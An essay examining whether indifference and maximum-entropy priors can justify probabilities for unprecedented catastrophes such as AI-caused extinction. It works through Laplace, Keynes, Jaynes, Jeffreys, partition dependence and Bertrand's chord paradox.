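# Indifference and maximum-entropy priors as grounds for the probability of unprecedented catastrophes

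## Three accepted grounds for a risk probability, and a possible fourth

Indifference priors and maximum-entropy priors are probabilities that people assign by a rule when they know too little to assign them otherwise. For example, if there are six possible outcomes and no reason to favour any of them, the rule gives each a probability of one sixth. Such rules are most tempting for events that have never happened, because the usual sources of a probability are scarce. A 10% chance of human extinction would justify very expensive precautions if the figure had a sound basis, so a policymaker who hears such an estimate will ask where it comes from.

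Policymakers now ask this about artificial intelligence (AI). In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and that he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He called the risk from today's systems low, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, and worried instead about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which might arise once AI systems start to improve themselves. A month later Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, asked several AI companies at a hearing to quantify the worst case. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied that she did not know, and that 1%, 10% and 20% would all be unacceptable. Menin called this "flippant at best", according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026).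 Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, as calling 10% "not unreasonable" and adding that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

P(doom) is the common shorthand for these figures, but people use it for different outcomes. Hubinger meant the death of all humans. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers about a broader outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the 1,321 who answered that question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

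### Induction, deduction and judgment

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) claim in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster has "only three known ways" to convince a skeptic of a probability: induction from past cases, deduction from a model, and subjective judgment. They find all three inadequate for estimating the probability of extinction by AI. *At a glance*, an index of their writing that runs into 2026, still lists the essay among their foundational pieces.

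Narayanan and Kapoor think a government, unlike someone who offers odds on a horse race, must be able to explain its forecast to skeptics. A policy such as restricting the open release of AI models burdens people who may reject the forecast behind it. The explanation need not be a proof, and they say all three ways of justifying a forecast require both parties to share some assumptions about the world that neither can prove.

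Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate induction with car insurance. An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the past accidents of similar drivers, who make up what statisticians call the reference class. The insurer always has some choice about how to narrow the class, for example by age or type of car, but estimates might vary by only 20% or so with the dataset. Narayanan and Kapoor see no class worth using for extinction by AI. People have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but the two argue that none of these is relevant to whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

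Freitas-Groff (2023) nonetheless used a number of reference classes to estimate the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do), in a self-described rough attempt on the website of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Depending on the class, the probability that AGI takes control of the resources that humans now control ranged from 5% to 60%, with a mean of about 16 to 26%. Freitas-Groff considers extinction, a separate outcome, a good deal less likely. Induction does yield numbers here, but they vary twelvefold with the analyst's choice of class, which is about what Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted.

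Deduction works from a model of how the event would come about, and the main example is asteroid impact. Nobody has seen an asteroid wreck civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts. From these they can work out how frequency falls as energy rises and extend the relation to sizes that nobody has observed. Researchers can then use data from nuclear weapons tests, with a few assumptions from physics, to estimate the energy needed to throw up enough dust to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this method mixes deduction and induction, and that it succeeds because the system is purely physical. With AI, the unknowns concern technical progress and governance. Some researchers have tried to model part of the problem by assuming that an AGI would need about as much computation as a human brain, but their assumptions are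 much shakier than the asteroid ones, and their models leave out loss of control.

The third ground is judgment, where the forecaster gives a number without a full derivation and asks others to trust it. Narayanan and Kapoor take their evidence from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. Participants spent months trying to persuade each other but still ended up far apart. The AI experts' median probability of extinction by AI before 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median among superforecasters, who had strong records on other questions, was 0.38%, and the lowest quarter of their estimates were too close to zero to tell apart from it on the published graph. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the participants' reasons and found speculation of the sort anyone might offer, with no quantitative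 models behind it.

A forecaster's track record can stand in for an explanation on elections, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it cannot for rare events. They compare two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event they forecast, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the truth. The other does too, except that she never goes below 1%, so she gives a one-in-a-million event the same 1% as a one-in-a-hundred event. Her error affects only one forecast in a hundred and worsens her score very little each time. Let ε be her floor, here 0.01. The logarithmic score depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened, and under it the average gap between the two forecasters is of order ε². The Brier score uses the squared error, and under it the gap is of order ε³. Random variation in an average of N scores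 shrinks only as 1/√N, so telling the two apart takes around 1/ε⁴ forecasts with the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ with the Brier score, or a hundred million and a trillion.

Those figures are somewhat inflated because the two forecasters in the example answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, much of the noise would cancel. A rough calculation for the logarithmic score then gives a figure closer to a hundred thousand, which is still more questions than a person could answer. A forecaster with a superb record may therefore overestimate extinction risks by a factor of ten thousand without anyone being able to tell from the record.

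The policy implications are disputed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, grants that nobody has access to an "objective" probability of doom but treats expert estimates as important inputs for setting priorities. Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer that governments choose policies that make sense across a range of possible risks. They argue that the existing probability estimates for AI lack a justification that a skeptic would have to take seriously, but they do not claim that assigning a probability to a unique event is impossible in principle.

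### A die that nobody has rolled

A possible fourth ground is ignorance itself, which Narayanan and Kapoor's essay does not discuss. By "priors", they mean the opinions that forecasters bring with them when they join the field. Yet one of their examples comes close to using ignorance as a ground. To illustrate deduction, they cite a story in which Sherlock Holmes puts the probability of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. The suspect is searching for a jewel inside one of six busts of Napoleon, does not know which, and is otherwise entirely predictable. From this model, Holmes can work out where the jewel might be, but to get an exact fraction he also has to weigh the busts against one another. The natural way is to treat each bust that might still hold the jewel as equally likely to hold it, and the only apparent support for doing so is that he has no reason to prefer one bust to another.

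One reader explicitly made a similar argument in the replies to the essay on its newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Most arrangements of atoms are not humans, the reader wrote, so someone with maximal uncertainty over arrangements of atoms should think doom very likely. This argument relies heavily on ignorance.

Suppose a gambler finds a six-sided die. She doesn't know how the weight inside it is distributed, has no record of past rolls, cannot examine the inside, and has nobody to ask who knows the die. Most people would say the probability of a six on the first roll is one sixth. They would say the same of a casino die, but the casino can support that number with a model based on the die's precise manufacture and a record of thousands of rolls. The gambler has neither. Even if she learned that the die was loaded, but not towards which face, one sixth would still seem reasonable. The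 ground for her number is that nothing she knows favours any face over the others.

Some vocabulary helps in saying what she has done. Her one sixth is a *credence*, a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The six faces form a *partition*, a list of outcomes of which exactly one must occur, and her credences across the list have to add up to 1. The credence she holds before she takes a piece of evidence into account is her *prior*, and the one she holds afterwards is her *posterior*. Bayes' theorem connects the two:

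posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the evidence is on one hypothesis than on another. Suppose the gambler has a 10% credence that the die is weighted so that a six comes up half the time, and a 90% credence that it is balanced. Her prior odds on the weighted die are 1 to 9. She rolls a six, which is three times as probable on the weighted die (1/2 against 1/6), so her odds rise to 3 to 9, a credence of 25%. A companion who started at 50% and saw the same roll would now be at 75%. Both have applied Bayes' theorem correctly, but they still disagree because they started with different priors, which the theorem doesn't determine.

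One possible starting point is an *ignorance prior*, a prior set by a rule meant to express lack of knowledge, without data, a model or expert opinion. The simplest example is the gambler's probability of one sixth for each face of a die. It follows from the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to outcomes when the evidence gives no reason to favor any of them. Maximum entropy extends the idea to cases where we know a little.

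Bayesians treat probabilities as credences and revise them by Bayes' theorem, but they disagree about whether anyone is obliged to use such a rule. On the subjective view, rationality requires little or nothing beyond consistency and correct updating. A gambler who starts with a credence of one half that the unknown die will land on six has made no error, so long as her other credences are consistent with that one. On the objective view, the evidence, or its absence, largely or wholly determines which credences are rational, so the gambler is wrong to favour one face for no reason.

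An objective Bayesian who calls the gambler's credence of one sixth "objective" claims that anyone with her information ought to hold the same credence. The die may well land on six far more or far less often than that. Many writers use the word differently. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against P(doom), uses it for frequencies in the world, such as the share of coin flips that land heads, and contrasts these with subjective probability.

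An objective view of probability would be valuable in disputes about catastrophe. Cosmos Institute complains that if one person puts P(doom) at 95% and another at 50%, both can be consistent, and no principle settles which is right. That is a fair description of the subjective view. If the objective view is correct and its rules apply to human extinction, at most one of these two people can be responding rationally to the evidence they share, and a skeptic can check the forecast against those rules instead of relying only on the forecaster's reputation.

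### What a fourth ground would have to do

Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for an explanation suggests two requirements for any new ground added to their list. First, it has to yield a number. Dwyer's reply to the City Council may be defensible as policy, but it left the council without a probability, as would a rule whose only output is "we cannot say." Second, the number has to come from a rule that a skeptic with the same information could apply to get the same figure, without trusting anyone's intuition.

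The rule must also not depend on the other three grounds. If equal probabilities for the faces of a die rest on a thousand recorded rolls, the ground is induction. If they rest on measurements of its balance, the ground is a model. Mixing grounds can improve an estimate, as it does for asteroids. But a probability for AI risk that draws on a reference class or on someone's judgment is open to the same objections that were the reason for seeking a fourth ground. Another reader of the newsletter proposed a Bayesian model built entirely from priors, with every assumption declared, so that people could test which assumptions change the answer most. This would be a real improvement on a bare guess, but the reader called the priors "informed but subjective", so the model would still rest on the third ground, judgment.

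The three established grounds all start from assumptions that both sides accept, so it would be unfair to require more of an ignorance prior. The gambler's partition is such an assumption, because she can see that the die has six faces and hardly any skeptic would dispute it. An AI catastrophe has no visible set of outcomes, so somebody has to list them before any rule can spread probability over them, and the skeptic is entitled to ask how they chose the list.

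## The case for deriving a probability from ignorance

The gambler who gives one sixth to each face of an unknown die is using a method that Laplace described in *Mémoire sur les probabilités* (1781). Laplace listed three ways to find the probability of a simple event. First, if a coin is uniform and its two faces are alike, we can see that heads and tails are equally possible. Second, we can repeat a trial many times and count the results. The third way, which the gambler uses, is to reason from ignorance. If two players of unknown skill play a game, we have no reason to suppose A stronger than B, so we conclude that A's probability of winning is one half. In Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, the first way is deduction and the second is induction, but their list has no counterpart to the third.

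Laplace thought that the coin's symmetry gave an absolute probability, whereas the one half for player A held only relative to our knowledge. The difference matters when the players meet more than once. Suppose the stronger player wins three games out of four, and nobody knows which player that is. A's chance of winning the first game is still one half. His chance of winning the first ten games is the average of (3/4)¹⁰ and (1/4)¹⁰, or about 2.8%, while ten tosses of a fair coin all come up heads only about 0.1% of the time. Similarly, someone who puts the chance of surviving a new danger for one year at one half, purely from ignorance, cannot multiply ten of those halves together to get the chance of surviving for ten years.

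### Equally possible cases

Laplace built a general theory on such reasoning in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation, 1902), which grew out of a lecture he gave in 1795. As a determinist, he thought that a mind that knew every force in nature and the position of everything would find nothing uncertain. A probability is therefore "relative, in part to this ignorance, in part to our knowledge". To calculate one, we reduce the possibilities to cases we are equally undecided about, which he called equally possible, and divide the number of favourable cases by the total.

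His example has three urns, one of which holds only black balls and the other two only white. Someone who is about to draw from urn C and doesn't know which urn holds the black balls should give black a probability of one third. Although the contents of the urns never change, the probability rises to one half if she learns that urn A holds white balls, and to one if she learns that urn B does too.

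Laplace knew that the cases had to be the right ones, and called their assessment one of the most delicate points of the theory. The mathematician d'Alembert had calculated the chance of throwing heads at least once in two tosses as two thirds, by counting heads on the first toss (which ends the game), tails then heads, and tails twice as three equal cases. Because everyone agrees how coins behave, Laplace could settle the matter by replying that heads on the first toss covers two of the four equally possible sequences, so the answer is three quarters.

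### Keynes and the alternatives that cannot be split

John Maynard Keynes gave the principle of indifference its present name; earlier writers had called it the Principle of Non-Sufficient Reason. In *A Treatise on Probability*, Keynes (1921) treated the equal probabilities the principle assigns as relative to what we know, and immediately added that the rule in its plain form leads to contradictions.

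*On the Principle of Indifference* (2012), a draft paper defending Laplace's theory, gives a simple example using a pack of cards. A drawn card is either a spade or not a spade, so a careless user of the rule assigns spades a probability of one half. The same reasoning assigns one half each to hearts, diamonds and clubs, and the four probabilities then add up to 2.

Keynes kept the principle of indifference but narrowed it. Before applying it, we have to judge which parts of our evidence are relevant. The colour of the balls in an urn is irrelevant if we draw by hand, but it becomes relevant if we draw with a magnet and the black balls are iron and the white ones tin. The relevant evidence must then have the same form for every alternative.

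He also barred any alternative we know how to split into further possible alternatives of the same form. "Not a spade" splits into three suits while "a spade" is a single suit, so the principle applies to the four suits but not to that pair.

Keynes concluded that his restriction on the principle of indifference excludes every case where the alternatives are a proposition and its denial, because the denial has no definite number of parts. His account therefore doesn't support the argument that a disaster either happens or doesn't and so has a probability of one half. The principle still yields numbers when each alternative contains a definite number of indivisible parts and the evidence bears equally on those parts, but he thought that in many cases no such parts exist.

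The philosopher Broad (1922), reviewing the book, noted that this leaves few measurable probabilities. He found the right structure in games of chance and puzzles about balls in bags, "but not in many other cases". Ramsey (1922), in *Mr Keynes on Probability*, argued that the new conditions narrowing the principle do not remove the contradictions.

Another old objection is that "equally possible" can only mean "equally probable", which would make Laplace's definition circular. *On the Principle of Indifference* answers that outcomes are equally possible when the evidence for each is equal, and evidence can be compared without mentioning probability. The paper also considers loaded coins, which seem to have the same two possibilities as fair coins but different probabilities. If a machine can toss a coin at any of ten speeds, starting with either face up, there are twenty possible tosses,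 and a symmetrical coin lands heads in ten of them. Loading the coin towards heads changes some of the tails to heads, so more than half of the equally possible tosses land heads. This is a good reply, but it relies heavily on the physics of the machine, and we are indifferent only about the machine's settings.

### The distribution of greatest entropy

Often we know too much about the outcomes to treat them as equally likely, but not enough to fix their probabilities. Edwin Jaynes, an American physicist, proposed in 1957 that we should then use the distribution with the greatest entropy among those that fit what we know.

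Jaynes (1968) made it a basic requirement in *Prior Probabilities* that identical information always lead to identical priors, so that priors would not vary from person to person. He thought the personal priors that subjective Bayesians allow belonged to psychology. He accepted an engineer's judgment of a machine when calculations of stress and wear supported it, since that judgment rested on facts.

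Entropy, in the sense that Claude Shannon gave it in his theory of communication, measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. For outcomes with probabilities p₁ to pₙ it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

With natural logarithms, a coin with a probability of 0.5 for each side has an entropy of 0.693. A coin with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has 0.325, and one that is certain to land heads has zero.

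Suppose we have a list of n outcomes and know only that exactly one will occur. Take two outcomes with unequal probabilities, p₁ greater than p₂, and move a tiny amount of probability δ from the larger to the smaller. The term −p log p changes at the rate −log p − 1 as p changes, so the move alters the entropy by

δ(log p₁ + 1) − δ(log p₂ + 1) = δ log(p₁/p₂)

This gain is positive whenever p₁ is larger than p₂, so if any two probabilities differ, some other distribution has more entropy. Entropy is therefore highest when all the probabilities are equal, and since they sum to 1, each is 1/n. With no further information, maximising entropy gives the same probabilities as indifference. The gain per unit moved also grows without limit as p₂ approaches zero, so maximising entropy gives every outcome on the list some probability unless the information rules it out.

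### Jaynes's die

The best-known example with partial information is a die problem from lectures that Jaynes gave at Brandeis in 1962 (Predictive Science Lab, *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables*). Van Enk (2014), in *The Brandeis Dice Problem and Statistical Mechanics*, describes it as a simple illustration that Jaynes invented for his method. Someone throws a die many times and tells us only that the average was 4.5, instead of the 3.5 expected from a fair die. The problem is to assign a probability to each face on the next throw.

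We now need the distribution with the greatest entropy among those with a mean of 4.5, so we may only move probability in ways that leave the mean alone. One such move takes δ from a face k and δ from the face k + 2, and gives 2δ to the face between them. By the same calculation as before, the entropy changes by

δ(log pₖ + log pₖ₊₂ − 2 log pₖ₊₁)

At the maximum this must be zero, because otherwise the move or its reverse would increase the entropy. It is zero only if pₖ₊₁ / pₖ equals pₖ₊₂ / pₖ₊₁, so each face is more probable than the one before it by the same factor. A mean of 4.5 requires a factor of about 1.449. The probabilities of faces one to six are then 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240 and 0.347.

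Other distributions also have a mean of 4.5, such as that of a die that shows only fours and fives, equally often. That distribution has an entropy of 0.69, compared with 1.61 for Jaynes's answer, and anyone who adopted it would be claiming that the other four faces never come up, which doesn't follow from the average.

The example is appealing for unprecedented events because it gives a definite probability of 0.347 for a six, even though nobody told us that this die has ever landed on six and an average of 4.5 is possible without one. But this probability doesn't come from ignorance alone. High numbers get higher probabilities because of a record of past throws, and we have to assume, by induction, that the record is long enough for its average to hold on the next throw. Our ignorance justifies only making the probabilities as even as that average allows.

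### Jeffreys and the change of scale

A die has six faces and a deck has four suits, but many unknown quantities can take any value in a range. Suppose we know nothing about θ, the yearly chance that a new type of dam will fail. If we spread our credence evenly over values of θ between 0 and 1, the probability that θ is below 0.5 is one half. A colleague who knows equally little might instead spread his credence evenly over θ², the chance that two such dams will both fail in a year if they fail independently. His probability that θ is below 0.5 is then one quarter.

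The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys wanted a rule that would give both people the same answer, since θ and θ² are only different ways of writing the same unknown. In 1946 he proposed a prior proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, I(θ), which measures how sharply the probabilities of the data respond to a small change in θ. Changing the variable from θ to φ multiplies the Fisher information by (dθ/dφ)², and so its square root by |dθ/dφ|. A probability density is multiplied by the same factor when we convert it from θ to φ, so we can apply Jeffreys's rule on either scale and the two priors will agree.

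For a yes-or-no trial, the Fisher information is 1/(θ(1 − θ)), so Jeffreys's prior is proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), which puts extra weight near 0 and 1. It gives a probability of about 6.4% that the dam's yearly chance of failure is below 1%, compared with 1% under the uniform prior on θ.

A drawback of the rule is that the prior depends on the data we plan to collect, because the Fisher information does. If we watch the dam for a fixed number of years and count the failures, we get the prior above. If we wait for the first failure and count the years, we get a different one, although we know the same about θ in both cases. Jaynes chose the scale by looking for symmetries in the problem. He needed a way to choose it because maximum entropy on a continuous range requires a base measure, which defines which distribution counts as uniform.

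### Guarding against the worst score

The philosopher Jon Williamson defends a modern version of objective Bayesianism in which our credences should obey the laws of probability, match the chances we know, and otherwise be sufficiently even across the basic outcomes. The last requirement is slightly looser than Jaynes's rule. In *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*, Williamson (2024) explains that Jaynes's principle selects the distribution of greatest entropy because it is the most non-committal about whatever the evidence leaves open. He thinks the principle needs a more general form before logicians can apply it to statements about "all" and "some".

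The order of these requirements matters in practice. If we know only that the chance of some failure lies between 1% and 10%, and we list only two outcomes, failure and no failure, the most even credence in failure that the evidence allows is 10%, the value closest to one half. A cautious regulator might like that result, but an engineer who thought the true chance was probably near the low end would have to produce evidence for it.

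One argument for assigning equal probabilities is that they minimize a forecaster's worst-case loss under the logarithmic score. Under this score, a forecaster loses −log q points if she gave probability q to the outcome that occurred. If she gives each of n outcomes probability 1/n, she loses log n whatever happens. Any other forecast gives at least one outcome a probability below 1/n, so she loses more than log n if that outcome occurs.

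The argument carries over to Jaynes's die. In Jaynes's distribution, each face is a constant factor more probable than the one before, so the loss −log pₖ falls by the same amount with each step up. The expected loss therefore depends only on the average throw, which we know is 4.5, so it is 1.61 whatever the die's true probabilities are. A forecaster who uses different probabilities has an expected loss above 1.61 if the true probabilities happen to be Jaynes's, because under the logarithmic score the true probabilities always have the lowest expected loss. Maximum entropy thus minimises the worst-case expected loss.

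This is a theorem, but someone can accept it and still reject the advice. A forecaster who gives a disaster a 1% probability loses 4.6 points if it happens and 0.01 if it doesn't, while one who gives it 50% loses 0.69 either way. The worst-case rule favours 50% however likely the disaster is, and the points don't depend on how bad it would be.

The result depends on the score too. With no information beyond the list, the Brier score also favours equal probabilities. But given a mean of 4.5, the forecast with the smallest worst-case expected Brier loss rises in equal steps, from 0.024 for a one to 0.310 for a six, rather than by a constant factor. Jaynes's probability for a one is more than twice as large. A skeptic who prefers the Brier score would therefore have grounds to derive a different number from the same information.

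### What the rule offers for an event without precedent

Even so, these methods are attractive when there is no record to consult. Jaynes's requirement that the same information should lead to the same probabilities is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor ask of a government. Two people who agree on the list of outcomes and on what they know can redo each other's calculations without trusting each other's intuition, and if their numbers differ, one of them has made a mistake. Jaynes wrote that the main purpose of maximum entropy was to extend Bayesian methods to problems where the prior probabilities cannot reasonably be interpreted as frequencies.

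The rule's other attraction is that someone who uses it correctly claims only what she has listed as known, and anyone who wants a different probability has to say what further information supports it. *Honesty in Inference*, American Scientist's review of Jaynes's last book, treats maximum entropy as a corollary of honesty.

Jaynes also required the information to be testable, meaning that we can check without ambiguity whether any proposed distribution agrees with it. "The quantity is below 6" is testable, and so is an average. His example of information that is not testable is that Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that the quantity might be greater than 100. We may think this relevant, but no known method turns it into a constraint. Much of what people know about possible catastrophes is like this, such as that engineers are uneasy or that a safeguard seems weaker than it did.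 To use such information we would first have to translate it into a number, which would bring back judgment.

Jaynes also did not promise that the numbers would be reliable. In his example of an impurity atom in a crystal, one weak piece of information gave an estimate of 0.48, with a standard deviation of 0.35, for a quantity that must lie between 0 and 1. He concluded that no accurate estimate was possible, and that the method predicts reliably only when almost all the probability falls in a narrow range.

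*Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* credits Jaynes with showing that the entropy of thermodynamics and Shannon's entropy follow from the same logic. Jaynes traced the success of statistical mechanics to its enormous number of possible microscopic states, which makes the distributions extremely narrow. A short list of ways the century might go doesn't have enough states to produce that effect. He also held that maximum entropy is most useful when observed frequencies disagree with it, since the mismatch points to a constraint that we have missed. We can't make that comparison for an event that has never happened.

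### From no preference to equal belief

All of these arguments depend on a step from "I have no reason to favour either outcome" to "I should believe each equally". The best defence of this step is Jaynes's consistency requirement. Suppose a person's evidence about outcomes A and B is exactly alike. Swapping the labels leaves her information unchanged, so she should assign the same probabilities as before, which means A and B must be equally probable. If she believed A more strongly, nothing in her evidence would account for the difference.

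This defence assumes that she has an exact credence in each outcome to begin with. Keynes wrote that the principle would be plausible if any two probabilities had to be either equal or unequal, but he believed that some cannot be compared at all. A person could also hold a range of credences, the same range for A as for B, and swapping the labels would still leave her state of belief unchanged. So symmetry supports treating the outcomes alike, but it yields a probability of one half only if she must also assign each outcome a single number.

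Keynes recounts that Victorian logicians disagreed about whether ignorance justifies a probability of one half. W. S. Jevons gave that probability to the statement "A Platythliptic Coefficient is positive" because he thought nobody could reasonably give another. George Boole held that complete ignorance of an event should be represented by the indefinite form 0/0, not one half. Keynes disagreed with Jevons and asked whether he would also have given one half to "A Platythliptic Coefficient is a perfect cube". He suspected that the familiar word "positive" had influenced Jevons's choice. He added that someone who knows no Arabic would hardly say that every statement in Arabic is as likely to be true as false.

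Keynes had a further reason for caution about numbers that come from ignorance. He thought an argument has a weight as well as a probability, and that its weight grows with the amount of relevant evidence, whether or not the probability changes. The gambler and a casino both give a probability of one sixth, but the casino's figure is based on thousands of rolls, while the gambler's has close to the least weight a probability can have. Reporting only the probability leaves out this difference in weight.

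The defence also assumes that the evidence is alike for both outcomes, which is a stronger condition than having no reason to favour either. The gambler knows nothing about one face of the die that she doesn't know about the others. But people who ask whether civilisation will collapse this century know a good deal about centuries in which it survived and nothing at first hand about collapse, and what they know about possible causes of collapse has no counterpart for survival. They may be unable to say which outcome their evidence favours, but swapping the labels would give them a different problem, so Jaynes's requirement does not oblige them to assign the outcomes equal probability.

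## The case against: answers that depend on how outcomes are divided

Keynes's example against the plain principle of indifference is a book that we haven't seen. We have no more reason to think it red than to think it some other colour, so the principle gives red a probability of one half, and likewise black and blue. If the book has a single-coloured cover, these probabilities can't total more than 1, but they add up to 3/2.

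Each of the three lists (red or not red, black or not black, blue or not blue) is a proper partition, and anyone who used only one of them would never contradict herself. But her probability for red would depend on the list. It would be one half on the first and lower on the second, where all the colours except black, including red, together get one half. This is called *partition dependence*, which means that a probability changes when we list or measure the same possibilities differently.

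### The finest list

An obvious repair is to apply the principle only to the most detailed list of outcomes we can make. Keynes proposed a version of this when he barred alternatives that we know how to split. Laplace used another when he corrected d'Alembert by giving each of the four sequences of two coin tosses a probability of 1/4.

The philosopher of science Norton, in *Problems for Probability*, traces that answer to our knowledge that somebody tossed both coins fairly and independently. If we know only that two coins are lying in a display case, they may belong to a collector who wants visitors to see both faces, in which case one head and one tail is almost certain. We can still list the four cases, but we no longer have a reason to give them equal probability.

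Norton also describes a diamond-shaped board of thirteen squares, with rows of one, three, five, three and one. Someone has chosen a square, and we don't know how. If we are indifferent between the five rows, each row has a probability of 1/5, and so do the single squares at the top and bottom. Both squares lie in the middle column, which must therefore have a probability of at least 2/5. But the board has the same shape when turned on its side, and indifference between the columns gives the middle column 1/5. A defender of the finest list will answer that each square should get 1/13. That is right if the person picked among the squares but wrong if she picked a row first, and we don't know which she did.

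The finest list of outcomes can also make it impossible to learn from experience. Suppose we draw balls, with replacement, from an urn that holds black and white balls in an unknown proportion. Two draws have four possible sequences, and indifference gives each a probability of 1/4. Half of the sequences that begin with black also end with black, so after one black ball the probability of another is still 1/2. By the same reasoning, it would still be 1/2 after 99 black balls in a row. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap preferred to treat each possible number of black balls as equally likely, whatever their order, which gives 2/3 after one black ball. *On the Principle of Indifference* objects that both lists leave out the urn's contents. If we know that the urn holds two balls, zero, one or two of them may be black, and treating these three cases as equally likely gives 5/6.

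This last calculation is the most convincing, because it separates our ignorance about the urn from our ignorance about the draw. But it depends on our knowing that there is an urn, that its contents stay the same, and how many balls it holds. With ten balls instead of two, the answer would be 0.7.

There is no finest list of colours for the book, because colours vary continuously and we can always split a range of wavelengths into smaller ones. If we instead give equal probability to equal ranges, the answer depends on whether we use wavelength or frequency, and neither scale is finer than the other. Visible light has wavelengths from about 400 to 700 nanometres, so the colours between 400 and 500 get a probability of 1/3. The same light has frequencies from about 430 to 750 terahertz, and on that scale the same colours take up 150 of the 320 terahertz and get 47%.

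### Bertrand's chord

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a geometrical version of the problem in 1889, long before Keynes wrote. He considered an equilateral triangle inscribed in a circle and a chord (a straight line joining two points on the circle) drawn at random. He asked for the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle.

All points on the circle are alike, so we can fix one end of the chord at a corner of the triangle. The chord can leave that corner at any angle within a 180-degree range. The two sides of the triangle that meet at the corner divide this range into three angles of 60 degrees, and only chords inside the middle one are longer than a side. If all angles are equally likely, the answer is 1/3.

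Or we can fix a direction and slide the chord across the circle. Chords get longer as they approach the centre, and each side of the triangle is half a radius from it. So a chord is longer than a side if it passes within half a radius of the centre. If all distances from the centre are equally likely, the probability is 1/2.

One can also choose the chord by its midpoint, which can be any point inside the circle. The chord is longer than a side if its midpoint falls within a circle with the same center and half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. If all points are equally likely, the probability is 1/4.

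Bertrand concluded, in Norton's translation, "None of the three is wrong, none is correct, the question is badly posed." He thought the trouble came from infinity, because an instruction to choose at random among infinitely many cases is incomplete. Norton's diamond board has the same trouble with only thirteen squares, which suggests that infinity isn't essential to it.

One reply builds on Bertrand's verdict and treats his question as several questions in one. Each has a single answer once we say how the chord is drawn, so the paradox disappears. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected that this gives up the principle, which was meant to turn an incomplete description into a definite probability. Shackel made the same objection in *Bertrand’s Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* (2007). Not knowing how someone will draw the chord is just more of the ignorance that the principle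 was supposed to handle.

Shackel also tried to eliminate the answer 1/4. All the diameters of a circle share one midpoint, so choosing midpoints at random gives diameters a probability of zero, which he finds objectionable. But the methods behind the other two answers also give diameters a probability of zero. A chord drawn at a random distance from the centre has no chance of lying at a distance of exactly zero, and a chord drawn at a random angle from a corner has no chance of pointing exactly at the centre.

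### Jaynes and the straws

In *The Well-Posed Problem*, Jaynes (1973) thought that Bertrand's question had one answer. Bertrand doesn't mention the circle's size, position or orientation, and Jaynes reasoned that if the question has a definite answer, it cannot depend on anything the question leaves open.

He pictured someone tossing straws onto a floor, and two observers who look at slightly displaced circles. A straw that crosses both circles makes a chord in each, and since this is one event, both observers should give it the same probability. Only one distribution satisfies this requirement. For a circle of radius R, the density of midpoints at a distance r from the centre is

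f = 1/(2πRr)

per unit of area. A thin ring at that distance, of width dr, has an area of 2πr dr, so its probability is dr/R. That is the same for every r, which means that all distances from the centre are equally likely and the answer is 1/2.

The physics seems to be right. A letter in Cut the Knot's *Bertrand's Paradox* reports that Charles Tyler threw straws until he had 128 hits and confirmed Jaynes's result. For 128 hits, Jaynes's answer predicts about 64 long chords and the next nearest answer about 43, so the test could distinguish between them. The letter also quotes Jaynes as claiming that his viewpoint was more useful in practice but perhaps not more correct in principle.

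Critics accept Jaynes's answer for tossed straws but doubt that Bertrand was asking about tossed straws. Shackel notes that Jaynes's two circles have to share their chords, as if every chord were part of a long line across the floor. Nothing in Bertrand's question links the chords of one circle to those of another. The physicist Alon Drory made a related objection, according to the blog post *failures and uses of Jaynes' principle of transformation groups* (2015). He proposed throwing darts with straws attached. If the darts land evenly across the circle and each straw points in a random direction, the chance of a long chord is about 61%, a fourth answer. Jaynes's symmetry gives 1/2 only for someone who already knows that the process is like tossing straws from a distance without aiming.

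Invariance does sometimes improve on simple indifference. Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, adapts a puzzle by the mathematician Richard von Mises about a glass of wine and water. All we know is that the ratio of water to wine lies between 1/2 and 2, so the ratio of wine to water does too. The probability that there is more water than wine is 2/3 if all values of the water-to-wine ratio are equally likely, but 1/3 if all values of the wine-to-water ratio are. Swapping the labels "wine" and "water" wouldn't change what we know, so more water and more wine ought to be equally probable. This symmetry rules out both uniform distributions and gives a probability of 1/2, although it leaves many other questions about the mixture open.

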